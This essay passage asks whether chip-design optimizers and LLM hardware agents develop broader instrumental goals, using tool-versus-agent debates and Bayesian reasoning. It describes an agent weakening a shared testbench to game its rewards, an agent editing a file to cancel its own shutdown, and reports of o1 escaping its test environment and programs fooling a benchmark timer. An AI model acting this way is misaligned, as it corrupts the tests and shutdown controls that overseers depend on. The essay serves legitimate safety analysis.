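A goal of minimizing chip area doesn't limit the resources a tool uses to pursue it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions that a goal of using as few resources as possible would limit an AI's growth. But finding a small circuit can take an enormous amount of computing, which an area score doesn't count.

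### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* divides optimizers into two groups. A selection process tries candidates, gets a score for each and then outputs one. A control process acts on a world and gets only one path through it, so each action can change what it can do next. Demski's main example of selection is simulated annealing, a method chip placers also use, and the main example of control is a heat-seeking missile.

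The arguments for instrumental goals fit control systems much better than chip design tools, because a control system's later actions depend on its resources and survival. A missile that turns the wrong way has used up fuel and time, whereas an annealing program that tries a terrible layout can go back to the previous one without losing anything.

Search and control often occur together. A chess program cannot take back a move in a game, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities. Demski also notes that a clever search acts partly as a controller, because every evaluation uses computing time and the program has to choose what to try next. Demski admits to still being somewhat confused about the distinction.

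AlphaChip combines selection and control. Within one layout, each macro limits where the next can go, but the program can always start again with an empty grid. Thompson's evolved circuits were produced by selection, but scoring a candidate meant running it on a real chip, so even rejected candidates had physical effects. An agent with a command line is much closer to a controller, because it may not be able to undo deleting a file or sending a message.

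### What the systems know and can change

| System | What it knows about the world outside the circuit | What it can change | What it keeps between runs | What it tries to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing placer | Nothing | Positions of blocks | Nothing | Estimated cost of the layout |
| ABC as a synthesizer | Nothing | Gates and their connections | Nothing | Mainly area and delay |
| AlphaChip | Nothing | Positions of macros | A trained network | Proxy cost of the finished layout |
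| RTLScout | What its language model learned in training | Design files | Written notes | Area and delay, if every check passes |
| Design Conductor | What its language model learned in training | Anything its command line permits | Files, if its users keep them | Speed targets set by its users |

Some conventional tools use facts about the chip's surroundings. A timing analyser, for example, allows for a temperature of 100 °C, but it treats that temperature as a fixed number and has no way to change it.

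AlphaChip's network carries skill from one circuit to the next, and it could also carry over an unintended goal. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. A network trained on circuits whose best layouts had memory blocks along the edges might likewise keep putting them there even when this made the chip worse. The network would have acquired that goal in training, but the goal would still concern only the circuit.

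Nothing that happens after these systems hand over a design improves their scores. The two agents differ from the older tools in what they can do and in the information they contain. A placer has no representation of a server, but a language model was trained on text about servers, shutdowns and people who want power.

### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people could get most of the benefit of advanced AI without building agents. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, an agent calculates which action would maximize some quantity and then takes that action. A tool does the same calculation but only reports the result. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. A tool also treats its data as fixed, so it doesn't collect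 more. Karnofsky objects that Omohundro assumes his conclusion by defining an AI as something that pursues goals by acting in the world.

A placer is a tool in this sense, since it outputs a file that its users can throw away, but Karnofsky also expects a tool to explain its answer in a way people can understand. Nobody can read a layout with a million cells, and in an automated flow the next program often uses it before anyone has looked at it. Chip designers rely on independent checks instead of explanations.

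Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticizing, had already written that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky adds that people couldn't check many of a powerful tool's answers, such as a DNA sequence that is supposed to cure cancer. Asking the tool to make its answers understandable creates a new problem, because it then has to predict how people will react and choose its words accordingly. Yudkowsky also points out that most software doesn't ask for approval, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mixture.

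Chip design supports parts of both positions. It shows that very strong search can run for decades without developing a goal that involves its users, and that people stop reading its output. But Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation doesn't apply to a placer, because pleasing the engineer doesn't change the wire length it is scored on. It would apply to a design agent whose developers rewarded it whenever an engineer accepted its work, since the agent could raise its score by writing a more convincing report about the same circuit.

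Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) warns that a tool that only searches for solutions can still be dangerous, because the best-scoring solution may be one nobody intended. Its examples include Thompson's tone discriminator and Layzell's oscillator search. It adds that a search clever enough to plan its own work might start by acquiring more computing power. *Tools want to become agents* makes the related argument that a tool looking for the best way to use its owner's resources may find that it is itself the most useful of them, and so recommend letting it act as an agent.

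A placer outputs only lists of coordinates, so it can return a bad layout but can't make that recommendation. A strong search through business plans, however, could return a fraudulent plan. The danger of a search therefore depends on what people ask it to find as well as how powerful it is.

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that market pressure favours agents, because systems that act and learn for themselves will be more intelligent and more valuable than tools that only advise people. Logic synthesis provides some support for this. Fišer and Schmidt got a far smaller circuit from the synthesis tool ABC just by choosing a different command, and an agent that learned to make such choices would be very valuable.

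Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers an alternative in which advanced AI consists of many services, each with a bounded task. A chip design flow already works much like this, with a separate program for each step. Drexler doesn't claim that this removes the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". A general agent could also use the services for its own purposes, because a placer works the same way whoever runs it.

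### Rewards that end with the task

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman think how far ahead a system's goals reach matters more than whether it acts. Their short-term systems include ones that drive cars or trade shares. The important thing is that people can judge each piece of work on its own, as they can judge a bridge design or a program. They expect most of AI's power to come from systems like these. Training for distant goals is harder because a long series of actions has more chances to reach a dead end. If each action has a 1% chance of reaching one, 37% of attempts survive 100 actions, but only 0.004% survive 1,000.

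They also argue that a long-term goal won't reliably emerge from short-term training unless it helps with the training objective. Their example is an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, which would earn a low reward now but make later rewards easy to get. But if its developers trained it to maximize the reward for each task separately, that training hasn't taught it to give up reward on one task to get more on later ones.

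The same reasoning applies to an agent that designs ten blocks of a chip using a shared testbench. Suppose an honest design passes 70% of the time and each pass earns a reward of 1. The agent could instead spend its time on the first block weakening the testbench, earn nothing for that block, and then pass the other nine. If training rewards the total over all ten blocks, weakening the testbench earns 9, while honest work earns an average of 7. If training rewards the work on each block only for that block's result, weakening the testbench loses an average of 0.7 on the first block and gets no credit for the later passes.

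But short-term rewards don't prevent ordinary gaming. If the agent could get a block to pass by weakening the testbench, rewarding each block separately would encourage it to do so. Barak and Edelman concede that a system may over-optimize a short-term measure, and that training on short tasks could accidentally produce long-term goals. They think regularization, which discourages extreme solutions in training, can probably deal with over-optimization. They also think avoiding accidental long-term goals would be easier than aligning a system deliberately built to pursue such goals.

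### How the scope of design tools could widen

One route to broader goals is through programs that tune the whole design flow. Synopsys's DSO.ai, introduced in 2020, uses reinforcement learning to choose settings for the company's design tools, runs the tools, and uses the resulting power, performance and area to choose better settings. This is a wider task than placement, but people still define the score and decide which settings the program may change.

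A tuner could use more resources without having any goal of its own. Suppose one of its settings is the number of processors for each run, up to 1,000. If more processors give slightly better chips and the score doesn't penalize using them, the tuner will learn to select all 1,000. This is a very simple instrumental reason to acquire resources, but the tuner can't go beyond 1,000 because the setting doesn't allow higher values.

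In the 2008 essay that opens the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, the economist Robin Hanson points out that tools can help improve each other in a cycle. ABC could be part of such a cycle, because synthesis tools help design the chips that run AI agents, and agents have now rewritten ABC. Yu and Ren set up the whole process, so the rewrite doesn't show that ABC had a drive to improve itself. But a process that keeps whichever version scores best could also keep code that recognizes the benchmark circuits and treats them specially, even if that code has no drive to survive.

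General language models widen the scope much more. People disagree about how far engineering requires an AI to plan like an agent. Some think a designer has to try ideas, see them fail and change course, which takes the same abilities as pursuing any long-term plan. Others think a large enough model might produce good designs directly from a specification, with little planning. Current hardware agents work in the first way, writing code, running the tools and trying again many times. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them behave more like agents, and that companies want this because their customers do.

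Finally, people may stop approving each step. Reviewing 1,000 decisions at five minutes each would take an engineer 83 hours. RTLScout's whole search for better multipliers cost about $65, so such reviews could easily cost more than the design work. Karnofsky suggested removing review steps gradually, after experience showed each was unnecessary. Yu and Ren's system already runs mostly without human approval.

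In all these cases, people choose to give the system a wider task or more freedom. An agent that designs a whole processor because someone asked it to hasn't developed a broader goal. It would have one if it pursued something that was neither part of its instructions nor helpful for designing the processor, and kept pursuing it when people gave it a different task.

### What evidence of a broader goal would look like

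An experiment could test directly whether a narrow optimizer has developed a broader goal, such as staying on. Suppose an agent has six hours to optimize a circuit, and its server will shut down after it submits the design. A file on the server can cancel the shutdown, but editing it takes ten minutes away from work on the circuit. The file works in half the runs, and in the other half the agent can see that it has no effect. An agent whose only goal is a good circuit has no reason to edit the file in either case, because the shutdown comes after the design is finished. If the agent edited the file mainly when it worked, that would be evidence that staying on was also one of its goals.

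The papers on AlphaChip, *PrefixRL*, RTLScout, Design Conductor and the self-evolved ABC report nothing like this. They don't describe looking for it either.

Outside chip design, If Anyone Builds It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This shows that a language model may use means its testers didn't expect. It isn't good evidence of a broader goal, because fixing the tests helped the model with its assigned task. The programs that fooled KernelBench's timer aren't good evidence of a broader goal either, for the same reason.

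### How much the absence of broader goals shows

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that capable agents tend to develop broader goals, and then learns that placers never have. By Bayes' rule, the odds change by the factor

P(placers show no broader goals, if capable agents tend to develop them) / P(placers show no broader goals, if capable agents don't)

A placer can only move cells, so it would almost certainly show no broader goals whether or not narrow optimizers tend to develop them. If the probability of seeing no broader goals is 0.99 in both cases, the Bayes factor is 1 and an initial estimate of 50% stays at 50%.

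Even if the second probability were 1, the estimate would fall only to 49.7%. Additional placers would add almost no evidence, because such tools all lack broader goals for the same reason, which is that they have no way to represent or pursue them. Multiplying 0.99 by itself 1,000 times, which gives about 0.00004, would wrongly treat the tools as independent pieces of evidence.

The record tests a narrower claim, that strong search for a narrow objective is enough by itself to produce broader goals. If that were true, somebody would probably have noticed a design tool with broader goals in decades of chip design. Suppose the chance of nobody noticing one would be 5% if the claim were true and 99% if it were false. Someone who began by giving the claim a 50% chance should then lower their estimate to about 5%. This is evidence against the idea that optimizing power alone is dangerous in this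 way, at least up to the strength design tools have reached. It isn't evidence against Omohundro's or Bostrom's arguments, which concern systems that act in the world.

The newer agents could provide better evidence because they have more ways to show a broader goal. Four of the hardware projects (RTLScout, Design Conductor, the self-evolved ABC, and Itoh and Kadomoto's processor) used agents that could change a design over many steps. Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that capable agents tend to develop broader goals, and that if they do, each project had a 10% chance of revealing and reporting one. Four projects with no such report would then lower the estimate to 40%. But if nobody was looking and the chance was only 1%, the estimate would fall only to 49%. A single experiment like the one with the shutdown file would provide stronger evidence. If it had an even chance of exposing the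 tendency and found nothing, the estimate would drop from 50% to 33%.
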